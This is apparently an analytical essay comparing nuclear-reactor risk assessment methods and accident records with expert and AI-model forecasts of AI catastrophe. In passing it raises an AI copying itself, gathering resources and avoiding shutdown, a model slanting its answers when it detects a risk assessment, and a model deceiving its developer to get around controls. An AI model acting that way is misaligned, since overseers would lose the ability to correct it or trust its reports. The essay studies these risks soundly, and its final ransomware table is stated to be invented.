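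By then the former rivals were working together. PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants* reports that EPRI, DOE and the NRC had spent four years building a joint model of earthquake sources to replace those from the late 1980s. Plants no longer had to choose between two sets of experts, but they also no longer had two conflicting estimates to show that the hazard was uncertain.

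### Weighting experts by their test results

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that weights experts by their performance on a test. The analyst asks them about quantities in their field whose true values the analyst knows but the experts don't. For each quantity, each expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile.

If an expert's probabilities are accurate, about 5% of the true values should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between it and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5% above that. For 20 questions, the expected counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. The accuracy score is the probability that an expert with accurate probabilities would miss these counts by at least as much as this expert did:

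| Expert | True values in each of the four ranges | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 |
| B | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 |

Expert B is overconfident, since six of the 20 true values fall outside ranges that should miss only two. The method also rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could score well on accuracy with ranges too wide to be useful. Each expert's weight is proportional to their accuracy score times a measure of how informative their ranges are, and an expert whose accuracy falls below a cutoff gets no weight. If B's ranges are twice as informative as A's, A gets about 82% of the weight and B about 18%.

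Suppose A had put the probability of an accident at 10⁻⁶ and B had put it at 10⁻³. The arithmetic mean is 5 × 10⁻⁴ with equal weights and 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ with weights based on the test. Using the test weights therefore reduces the estimate by a factor of less than three, while an equally weighted geometric mean would reduce it by a factor of 16.

Cooke's method usually does better than equal weighting on the test questions, but that comparison favors it if the same questions set the weights. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen checked 14 studies by leaving out one question at a time, setting the weights with the rest, and predicting the missing answer. Cooke's method did better than equal weighting in nine of them. If the two methods were equally good, Cooke's would do better in nine or more studies about one time in five by chance.

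Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 newer studies in 2017. They set the weights with 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. Cooke's method had a better combined score than equal weighting in 26 of the studies, which would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times. Its advantage came from narrower ranges, which were about twice as informative, but its accuracy score was lower. That is a drawback when estimating the probability of a rare catastrophe, because ranges that are too narrow can make the mean too low.

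Testing also takes more time and money, and it may conflict with other reasons for choosing a panel. In their joint studies of the consequences of reactor accidents, the European Commission and the NRC had all the experts explain their answers in writing, and weighted them equally because the panels had been chosen to balance different interests.

The test questions also have to resemble the question the analyst cares about. Analysts can test an expert on radioactive fallout against measurements from field experiments, which are fairly close to the quantities needed for an accident study. They have no comparable test for the probability that a pressure vessel will burst. An engineer might predict common pump failures very well and still be wrong by a factor of 1,000 about a failure nobody has seen.

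## Expert disagreement about AI catastrophe

Nuclear analysts mostly asked experts narrow questions and put the answers into a larger calculation. Nobody on the Reactor Safety Study asked an expert for the overall chance of a meltdown, although the AEC had done so for WASH-740.

AI experts have estimated both step probabilities and overall probabilities. SaferAI's cybersecurity specialists estimated step probabilities, each for one part of an attack. Most of the figures in the news are overall probabilities, for which one person considers everything that might lead to or prevent a catastrophe and names a percentage. People in the AI industry call this percentage "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom".

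A reader who doubts a step probability can replace it and redo the calculation. A single overall probability doesn't allow this, but it can account for disasters that no risk model includes. The two kinds of estimate can also contradict each other. An expert may put the overall chance at 5% yet give step probabilities that multiply to 0.1%, and probably won't notice unless someone asks for both.

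### The main surveys

AI Impacts, a think tank in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. On average, they estimated a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction, according to IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024). The question had no deadline. The survey's organizers wrote that there were signs that these experts "are not accurate forecasters" across the questions, as quoted in Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026).

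The Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded, ran a more elaborate exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. The other 80 were experts in AI, nuclear weapons and other fields. Participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams, tried to persuade one another and then revised their forecasts. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to reward the forecaster, so for such questions the organizers rewarded participants for predicting other forecasters' answers.

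A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of all people within five years, and "extinction" included any fall in population to below 5,000. These are the median forecasts for 2100:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% | 2 |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |

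The participants could trace much of the disagreement about nuclear weapons to whether smoke from burning cities would cause a "nuclear winter". This is one step in the scenario, and scientists can study it.

The choice of participants may explain some of the gap on AI. About 42% of the experts had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Wording had an even larger effect in a parallel survey of the general public, whose median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to one in 15 million when the organizers changed how they asked the question.

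The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which answers new questions every few months. The 277 experts in its *Wave 2* (2025) included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than 10% of people within five years. The median estimates were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

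These estimates depended heavily on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports separate forecasts for a slow scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median for 2050 was 1% in the slow scenario and 5% in the rapid one. For 2030 the gap was relatively wider, at 0.08% and 1%. Someone who disagrees with the panel's 2% may therefore disagree about the pace of AI progress rather than about how dangerous a given AI system would be.

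For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the institute also asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems acquired certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The second estimate is closer to a step probability, because it links the risk to a test result that anyone can look up. According to the institute's overview, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but later testing indicated that it had already done so by April 2025.

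A survey of 272 experts by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland produced much higher figures. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning, and revise their answers over several rounds (IDM, *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that if nothing changes, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks a chance of more than 10% of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. But the survey counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights (University of Queensland, 2026). That threshold is far lower than the death of 10% of the world's population, which is about 800 million people.

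### The same event and the same dates

Reactor analysts avoid confusion about dates by giving frequencies per reactor-year. Converting the AI forecasts to average yearly probabilities helps in a similar way. The panel's median for an AI catastrophe is about 0.07% a year up to 2030 and 0.09% a year from 2030 to 2050. For the same event, the 2022 tournament's medians are about 0.03% a year for superforecasters and 0.16% for AI experts. The highest of these group medians is about six times the lowest.

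The Delphi results are harder to reconcile with the others. The panel's experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, and a one in four chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. That implies a probability of roughly 16% by 2031. A chart in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) shows that the most likely single risk in the Delphi survey had a 21.5% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The chance that at least one of the survey's 24 risks would become catastrophic must be at least as high, even though the survey's threshold for deaths was 20,000 times the panel's. Some of the gap may arise because only the Delphi experts counted the collapse of democracy.

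Forecasts differ much more between individuals than between groups. Shendruk notes that in nearly every group in the 2022 tournament, forecasts of AI-caused extinction by 2100 ranged from 0% to about 75%. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. Differences in definitions and dates therefore explain much of the apparent conflict between surveys but little of the disagreement between individuals.

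### What debate changed

People may disagree because they have not heard each other's best arguments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* with 22 people chosen for their opposing views. The "concerned" participants, all experts on the subject, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the "skeptical" participants, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower.

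After extensive discussion, neither side moved much toward the other. The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. By the participants' own forecasts, learning the answer would narrow the gap of 20 percentage points by only about one point on average.

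The two sides were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The skeptics' median estimate was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when and how things might go badly wrong. The organizers had picked people with settled opinions, so a typical group of experts might revise their estimates more. But estimates in the tournament, which did not select people for disagreement, had not converged much either.

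### "More than 10%"

On September 8, 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". McGreevy (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* that Hubinger was responding to a colleague who had resigned and accused the company of reckless development. His figure implies a yearly chance of more than 1%, about 15 times the panel's rate, although the panel was considering an event that 90% of people could survive.

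News reports soon changed the claim. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reported "more than 10%" as 10%, though she also mentioned that Hubinger considered current risks low. Shendruk gave the deadline as 2030. Sources have also changed other people's estimates. Scribner described the 10% to 25% estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as the chance of a "catastrophic outcome", while the Forecasting Research Institute has cited his 25% as the chance of human extinction.

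Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, pointed out that Hubinger had earlier put his "chance of existential risk from AI" at around 80%. The two figures may be compatible, since an existential catastrophe could leave people alive or happen after 2036, but few readers of either figure would have known that.

The main objection was that such figures sound scientific when no science exists to support them. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, contrasted Hubinger with epidemiologists during the Covid pandemic, who could work from earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology. No field has a record of predicting AI-caused extinction, so in Gold's view researchers should explain the danger without giving a probability. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who himself gives a probability of 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody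 who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, argued that people assume an expert's probability comes from an established procedure because most of the probabilities they meet, such as rain forecasts and surgery odds, do. Valentine was replying to the common defense that a probability only reports how strongly the speaker believes something. Valentine also considered several remedies and found a drawback in each. For example, a speaker can explain that no good model exists, but journalists tend to quote the number without the explanation.

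Wright also reported the suspicion that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Another Anthropic researcher, Drake Thomas, answered that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Knowing whether an estimate is sincere would not settle much about whether it is accurate.

### Should governments ignore these numbers?

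Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case against such estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They start from the premise that a government has to justify costly restrictions with reasons a skeptic could accept. They then argue that there are only three ways to justify a probability, and that all three fail for AI.

**Counting similar cases.** An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of other drivers, but nobody has a set of cases that resemble an AI catastrophe. The blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend in deaths caused by AI so far would describe current systems, but people are worried about future ones. Choosing cases is difficult even for nuclear war. Some tournament participants counted one or two hostile uses of nuclear weapons in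 77 years, and others counted none. One team found that such choices changed its estimates by a factor of ten or more.

Researchers cannot derive the probability of AI catastrophe from a theory, because no theory predicts what advanced AI systems and the people who use them will do in the way that the law of gravity predicts an asteroid's path.

A forecaster could have an excellent record and still be far too pessimistic or optimistic about rare disasters. Superforecasters have earned their reputation on questions whose answers are neither nearly certain nor nearly impossible, and the usual scoring rule, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, barely penalizes errors about very small probabilities. Forecasting 60% for a fair coin loses 0.01 points on average compared with forecasting 50%. Forecasting 1% for an event with a true probability of 0.01% loses only about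 0.0001 points compared with the correct forecast, despite exaggerating the risk a hundredfold.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should disregard the estimates and choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

In 1975, core melts would also have failed the first test, but Rasmussen's team could estimate their probability from the failure records of individual parts. The argument is therefore stronger against estimates of overall probability than against estimates for individual steps, though for many of the steps in an AI risk model the evidence is no better than it is for the overall probability.

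One reply is that a government can't avoid relying on some estimate of the probability. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that costs $10 trillion. On a simple comparison of costs and benefits, the precaution is worthwhile if the chance of the disaster is above 0.2%. A government that rejects it because the costs exceed the expected benefits is implicitly assuming a lower chance. This is a good reason to state assumptions openly, but it doesn't make any particular expert's estimate reliable. The argument also matters less for policies that are worthwhile at any level of risk. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject many restrictions on AI partly because they think restrictions could increase the risk, and critics have answered that this forecast is uncertain too.

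Another reply is that words can hide disagreement. The skeptics and the concerned experts could both have agreed to Valentine's example of a cautious phrase, "a small but serious chance", without discovering that one side meant 0.12% and the other 20%. Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, argued in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that numerical forecasts also make people accountable, because others can check who has been right about AI progress. That works for near-term questions, but for the catastrophe itself, setting a deadline and waiting is "not wholly satisfactory", as Harford (2026) observed in *The problem with P(doom)*.

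### Asking AI models instead

Three days after Hubinger's post, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a public dashboard of catastrophe forecasts made by AI models. Every week, each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The institute reports the median of four models.

| AI catastrophe by the end of | Expert panel | AIRO at launch |
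|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the models' individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5% at launch. Harford later put the 2050 figure below 5%. The outlook for 2050 can't have changed much in a few weeks, so some of the difference probably came from the models' inconsistency.

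The case for taking these forecasts seriously rests on ForecastBench, a test the institute created. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, its questions come from prediction markets and from databases on subjects such as armed conflict and share prices. Nobody knows the answers when the models make their forecasts, so the models can't have memorized them. In July 2026 an AI model matched the superforecasters on the test. On a harder set of questions from busy prediction markets, an AI system that did as well as superforecasters on ForecastBench was less accurate than the market. Combining the system's forecasts with the market's was more accurate than using the market's alone.

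This is good evidence of skill on ordinary questions, but it has the same scoring problem as a superforecaster's record, because confusing one in 100 with one in 10,000 would barely worsen a model's ForecastBench score.

Researchers also use AI models in place of specialists in risk models, as in SaferAI's cyber study. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) found that a simulated panel took minutes instead of months, and that in one case its estimates were closer to a human panel's than two human panels' estimates were to each other. Such agreement is useful for saving experts' time, but it doesn't show that either panel is right. The difference between the two human panels suggests that at least one of them was wrong.

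Jackson and colleagues also raise the problem of "epistemic circularity", which arises because the systems producing the estimates are built the same way as the systems being assessed. A model may share the blind spots that make another model dangerous. A sufficiently capable model might also detect that it is taking part in a risk assessment and slant its answers.

AIRO's first results give no sign that the models understate the danger from AI. The models' median forecast for a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 was 8.5%, and the expert panel's was 4.2%. Subtracting each group's median forecast for AI catastrophe, which is only an approximation, leaves about 2.5% and 2.2%, so nearly all of the difference comes from the models' higher forecasts for AI. But those higher forecasts may reflect what people have written, including published forecasts that the models can find on the web. All four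 models also came from OpenAI or Anthropic, and models from the same company tend to make similar mistakes.

### Comparison with the nuclear procedure

The better AI exercises share several features with the nuclear panels. The tournament, the expert panel and AIRO all defined the event and the deadline and collected written reasons. Participants in the tournament and the Delphi survey saw one another's arguments before giving their final answers. Hubinger's post specified a clear event and a deadline but gave no reasoning from which a reader could reconstruct the 10%.

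They differ most in what the experts had to estimate. Apart from the epidemic study and the panel's slow and rapid scenarios, the AI surveys have each participant do the whole calculation instead of asking about one step at a time. When two participants' estimates differ by a factor of 170, an organizer can't easily tell which step they disagree about.

The AI surveys also lack an integrator like the seismic committee's. They mostly report medians, which can hide a worried minority. If 80 experts say 0.1% and 20 say 20%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is 4.1%. An integrator would have to decide how much weight the higher estimates deserve and explain that decision.

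In Livermore's second round of earthquake interviews, the experts saw what their earlier answers implied. An organizer could easily improve AI forecasts in the same way, by showing experts the yearly rate their forecasts imply, or the product of the probabilities they gave for each step. The experts could then revise whichever they trusted less, their original answers or the implied figure.

Few of the AI experts have answered anything like Cooke's test questions, but the panel is starting to collect forecasts that could be used to test them. In the same round as the catastrophe forecasts, its members predicted the cybercrime losses that the FBI will report. The median forecast for 2026 was $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The institute will be able to score those answers within a year or so.

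## Checking estimates against accidents and near misses

An estimated core melt frequency is much harder to check than a forecast of next year's cybercrime losses, because reactors can run for decades without a melt even if the estimate is far too low.

If the true rate is λ per reactor-year, the chance of no accident in n reactor-years is exp(−λn). That chance is 5% when λn is about 3, so an accident-free record gives this limit:

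95% upper bound ≈ 3 / n

Three hundred reactor-years without a core melt rule out only melt rates above about one in 100 per reactor-year. Engineers would have needed 60,000 reactor-years without a melt to confirm that the rate was no higher than the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of one in 20,000. The 100 reactors that the study expected by 1980 would have taken 600 years to reach that total.

A single accident also leaves the rate very uncertain. After one accident in n reactor-years, the 90% range for the true rate runs from about 0.05/n to 4.7/n, a factor of more than 90.

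### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, two months after the NRC withdrew its support for the study's numbers, Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost the water supply to its steam generators. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped, according to Rosztoczy's *Root Causes of the Three Mile Island Accident*. The operators then cut back the emergency cooling because their instruments suggested the reactor had too much water.

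The operators at Three Mile Island missed several signs that the reactor had too little water. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* recounts that they did not ask where the water in the reactor building was coming from. About 39 minutes into the accident, detectors outside the reactor vessel began to register more neutrons because there was less water to block them, but nobody knew what the readings meant. About half of the core melted, but little radioactive material escaped.

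Rasmussen's team had foreseen this kind of accident in general terms, since it ranked small losses of coolant and human error high among the risks. The accident restored the reputation of probabilistic risk assessment, which the NRC later said had been "dead" for two months.

The team had not foreseen the sequence. Minogue (1983), then director of the NRC's research office, judged in *Interim Research Information Letter 136* that analysts could readily predict which systems would fail in such an accident, but that they modeled "errors of commission" (harmful actions, as opposed to failures to act) poorly. A typical event tree had a branch for operators who fail to start the emergency cooling, but none for operators who turn it down while it is working.

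The Three Mile Island accident happened after about 400 reactor-years of commercial operation in the United States. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* found it consistent with WASH-1400's probability for a release of that size. The accident fits the study's estimate for core melts less well. With the study's median of one in 20,000 per reactor-year and error factor of 5, the chance of at least one melt in 400 reactor-years was about 3%. With an error factor of 30, it would have been about 9%. The accident is therefore moderate evidence that the study's uncertainty range was too narrow, as Lewis and colleagues had said, but it doesn't show that the median was wrong.

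### Scoring near misses

Lewis and colleagues had recommended that the NRC analyze accident precursors with the study's methods, and the agency started a program to do so in 1979. Its analysts score each event by the probability that it would have led to core damage.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two kinds of calculation. After an event that could start an accident, such as a loss of outside power, the analyst treats the equipment that failed as failed and gives everything else its usual failure probability. If an inspector finds broken equipment that hasn't been needed, the analyst calculates how much the chance of core damage rose while the equipment was out of service.

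Suppose the plant with two generators loses its grid connection and one generator doesn't start, but the other does, so the core is never in danger. The second generator had a 0.05 chance of failing, and the operators had a 0.1 chance of failing to connect the cable from the neighboring plant, so the score is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, or one in 200.

Now suppose the grid never failed, but an inspector finds that one generator has been broken for three months. The chance of a grid failure in that time was 0.01, so the score is about 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.1, or one in 20,000.

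Analysts estimate core damage frequency by adding up the scores and dividing by the number of reactor-years. Two hundred events that each score one in 200 count as much as one accident. Analysts still need a model, but only for the part of the sequence that didn't happen. Minogue warned that the estimate becomes less reliable the further they have to extrapolate, which makes core damage frequency the least reliable of the program's results.

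The program's first report, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982), screened about 19,400 reports of events from 1969 to 1979, examined 529 in detail and identified 169 precursors. Fifty-two of these had an estimated chance of at least one in 1,000 of leading to severe core damage, and about 38% of the 52 involved human error. The largest contributors were the Three Mile Island accident, the Browns Ferry fire, and a 1978 event at Rancho Seco in California, where a dropped light bulb caused a short circuit that cut power to many of the instruments.

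These results undermine the comfort the Lewis group took in September 1978 from the lack of recognized precursors. Precursors had occurred by then, but nobody had been looking for them systematically. The Rancho Seco event had happened six months earlier. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had cut back the emergency cooling there too, though they noticed the open valve in time.

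Minarick and Kukielka put the frequency of severe core damage between 1.7 and 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years, 34 to 90 times the Reactor Safety Study's median for core melts. Three Mile Island alone accounted for about half of the estimated frequency. William Cottrell, who directed their center at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, wrote in the preface that the estimate could be two or three times too low, or 10 to 100 times too high. He asked whether anyone could really say if such an accident would happen every four years or every hundred under the conditions of early 1979.

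Many of the individual failure rates were nevertheless within a factor of 10 of the study's. Minogue thought the totals differed mainly because of common-cause failures and subtle interactions between systems, which the models of the time could not represent.

### The industry's recalculation

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up after Three Mile Island, concluded that the estimate was 30 times too high. Dividing by 30 gives a range of one in 18,000 to one in 6,700 per reactor-year, which is close to the Reactor Safety Study's figure.

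According to Minogue, the institute argued that the event trees were too general to reflect the equipment at each plant, that they understated operators' ability to improvise, and that some of the failures were irrelevant. These are reasonable criticisms. But the institute also extended the count of reactor-years into 1982 without adding any precursors from the extra years, which automatically lowers the rate.

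The institute also allowed for repairs that plants had made after the accidents. The argument for this is that a rate should describe the reactors now running. In *Board Notification*, Purple (1982) told the NRC's licensing boards that changes the agency had already required should remove about 85% of the risk that Minarick and Kukielka had found. If so, the rate would fall to between one in 3,900 and one in 1,500.

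The argument against removing accidents from the record once their causes have been repaired is that every serious accident leads to repairs. An analyst who removes them will therefore always have an empty record, however often new kinds of accident occur. The next accident is likely to come from a weakness that nobody has repaired.

It is better to keep an old accident in the count but give it less weight if there is evidence that the repairs worked. Precursors can supply that evidence, because the events a repair is meant to prevent should become rarer if the repair works. Minogue's preliminary figure for 1980 and 1981 was about one in 4,000 reactor-years, and accidents starting with a loss of feedwater seemed to make up a smaller share of the risk. But only eight events in those two years scored above one in 1,000, so he had little confidence in the size of the decrease. Oak Ridge National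 Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents* later similarly found that not every decrease was statistically significant, but that together they pointed to a lower frequency.

Minogue also compared the precursor results with the probabilistic risk assessments published by then, whose estimates averaged about one in 3,300 per reactor-year. He found the two "not inconsistent" once he left out Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco. The comparison assumes that the repairs had worked in all three cases.

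### Forty years of precursors

The NRC still scores events this way. Forester's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents* counted 109 precursors in 1982 and 1983. Hunter's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counted 74 in the ten years to 2024, the lowest total for any decade of the program. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because since 1988 the program has screened out simple shutdowns in which no safety equipment failed.

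Hunter found no significant trend in the overall rate during those ten years and took this as a sign that safety programs remained effective. However, failures of emergency diesel generators had produced 16 precursors in three years, equaling the program's record. Two losses of outside power accounted for about 65% of the decade's total risk. The number of precursors is therefore a poor measure of risk on its own, because one bad event can outweigh dozens of minor ones.

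### Chernobyl and Fukushima

On April 26, 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test of its emergency power supply. The operators had disabled several safety systems. The reactor's design allowed its power to rise when its cooling water boiled, and it had no containment building like the one at Three Mile Island. Chernobyl is weak evidence about the Reactor Safety Study's numbers, which applied to American designs, but stronger evidence against the common fault-tree assumption that safety equipment will be switched on unless it is broken or under repair.

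The 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan tested an estimate by the plant's owner, TEPCO, which had calculated a core damage frequency of about one in a million per reactor-year at full power. By March 2011, the plant's six reactors had run for a total of about 200 reactor-years, so if the figure was right, the chance of any core damage in that time was about one in 5,000. That month, an earthquake cut the grid connection, a tsunami flooded most of the backup power equipment, and three reactors melted down.

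According to the National Research Council, the figure was so low partly because TEPCO's analysts assessed each reactor separately. They considered a total loss of power, but assumed that the reactor could borrow electricity from its neighbor. Unit 5 did survive this way, using a working generator at Unit 6, but Units 1, 2 and 3 could not because their neighbors had lost power too. The calculation also left out all external hazards, including tsunamis, for which Japan had no risk assessment guidelines. The one-in-a-million estimate therefore covered only part of the risk, and readers who took it for the whole were badly misled.

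### Comparing the count with the calculations

The world's commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. The table applies several estimates to that total, although they were meant for particular plants and periods.

| Estimate | Rate per reactor-year | Expected in 20,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| TEPCO, internal accidents only | 1 in 1 million | 0.02 |
| Reactor Safety Study, median | 1 in 20,000 | 1 |
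| Average of assessments published by 1983 | 1 in 3,300 | 6 |
| Precursors, 1969–1979 | 1 in 590 to 1 in 220 | 34 to 90 |

The usual count is three accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the true rate were one in 20,000, three or more accidents would happen about 8% of the time. If it were one in 3,300, three or fewer would happen about 15% of the time. Half a century of operation therefore doesn't clearly distinguish between two estimates that differ by a factor of six, but it does show that the precursor estimate for the 1970s is far too high for the whole period, either because the estimate was wrong or because reactors became safer.

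The count is open to dispute. Fukushima was one accident, but three cores melted, and counting each separately would bring the total to five. Some people would add partial melts in early prototypes, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966. Others would leave out Chernobyl because nobody builds that type of reactor any more. A government asking how often the world will see a nuclear disaster should count Fukushima once, but an engineer estimating how often a core melts should count it three times, without treating the three meltdowns as independent.

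### What a precursor program for AI would need

ChatGPT came out four years ago, and no AI catastrophe has happened since. By the 3/n rule, this rules out only rates above about three catastrophes every four years. Counting uses instead of years doesn't help much. A billion conversations without a catastrophe would limit the rate to three per billion, but at ten billion conversations a year, that rate would still allow 30 catastrophes annually.

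The rule also assumes a constant rate, but developers replace AI systems within months and attackers adapt. Jackson and colleagues point out that attack and defense both change from month to month, and sometimes during a single attack. A model that fits last year's events may therefore predict this year's poorly.

Near misses would provide evidence sooner than accidents, but Jackson and colleagues report that they are not well documented. The NRC's program depends on three things that AI lacks: a definition of a precursor, a legal duty on plants to report events, and a risk model of each plant for scoring those events. For broken equipment, the NRC defines a precursor as any event that raises the chance of core damage by at least one in a million.

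The scoring would be the hardest part. Suppose a dangerous request gets past three of a chatbot's four safeguards and the fourth stops it. The score is meant to show how likely such an event is to end in catastrophe, so it includes the chance that the fourth safeguard fails, even though it worked this time. Each safeguard misses 5% of such requests, and anyone who gets the answer has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If the safeguards fail independently, the score is 0.05 × 0.001, or one in 20,000. But if a fifth of each safeguard's misses come from a shared cause that defeats all four, the fourth will miss about 99% of the requests that the other three miss, and the score is about one in 1,000. Two analysts who agree on every fact about the event could therefore give scores that differ by a factor of 20 because they make different assumptions about shared causes.

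A developer could begin with a cruder system, in which outside reviewers examine every dangerous request that only one safeguard stopped. This would show whether such cases were becoming more common, even if nobody could yet say how close each one came to causing a catastrophe.

### Incident databases and reporting laws

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely mostly on news reports. They are useful for finding new types of failure, but they miss events that no journalist heard about. They also don't record how much people used the systems involved, so nobody can calculate a rate from them.

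The newer AI laws mostly require developers to report accidents, not near misses. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents", which it defines by the harm they cause, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. Most of its categories also require actual harm, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Neither law clearly covers a request that gets past three safeguards before a fourth stops it.

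Developers also have reasons not to report, since a report can lead to lawsuits or bad publicity. Participants at Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested legal protection for companies that report in good faith, and an independent body to receive the reports. They cited NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which exists because airlines hesitated to share data directly with regulators.

### Testing the cyber study

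Cyberattacks are common enough to test an AI risk model now. In their cyber study, Murray and colleagues estimated that AI raises the expected damage from most of the attack types they covered. They call their results illustrative, not a forecast, so an analyst would have to turn them into forecasts before testing them.

Some 2026 data already offer evidence about the direction of the change. The news site Clubic reported in November, in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, that the year's count of recorded software flaws had passed 100,000, over twice the 2025 total. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the surge to AI. Attackers exploited about 1.4% of the flaws in both years, which implies about 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026 and fewer than 700 in 2025.

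That doubling fits the cyber study's prediction that risk would rise, but it is a weak test. Attackers may use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands, so the damage could have grown by much more or much less than a factor of two. The share of flaws exploited should have risen if AI had mainly helped attackers exploit them, or fallen if it had mainly helped defenders find flaws that attackers never use. The share did not change, although it may still rise as investigators discover more of the year's attacks.

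Total losses are also a poor test unless the analyst allows for the existing trend. Losses reported to the FBI grew by about 34% a year between 2021 and 2024, from $6.9 billion to $16.6 billion. If that growth continued, they would reach about $30 billion in 2026, which is close to the expert panel's forecast of losses under rapid AI progress. Most of these losses also come from fraud, while most of the cyber study's scenarios involve break-ins.

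A better test would compare several forecasts of one scenario, all made in advance. Ransomware against small companies is the obvious choice, because human and simulated experts both estimated it and disagreed widely. The numbers here are invented.

| Basis of the forecast | Successful attacks next year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Past trend | 1,300 | 1,000 to 1,700 |
| Simulated experts | 2,000 | 1,200 to 3,300 |
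| Human experts | 10,000 | 3,000 to 35,000 |

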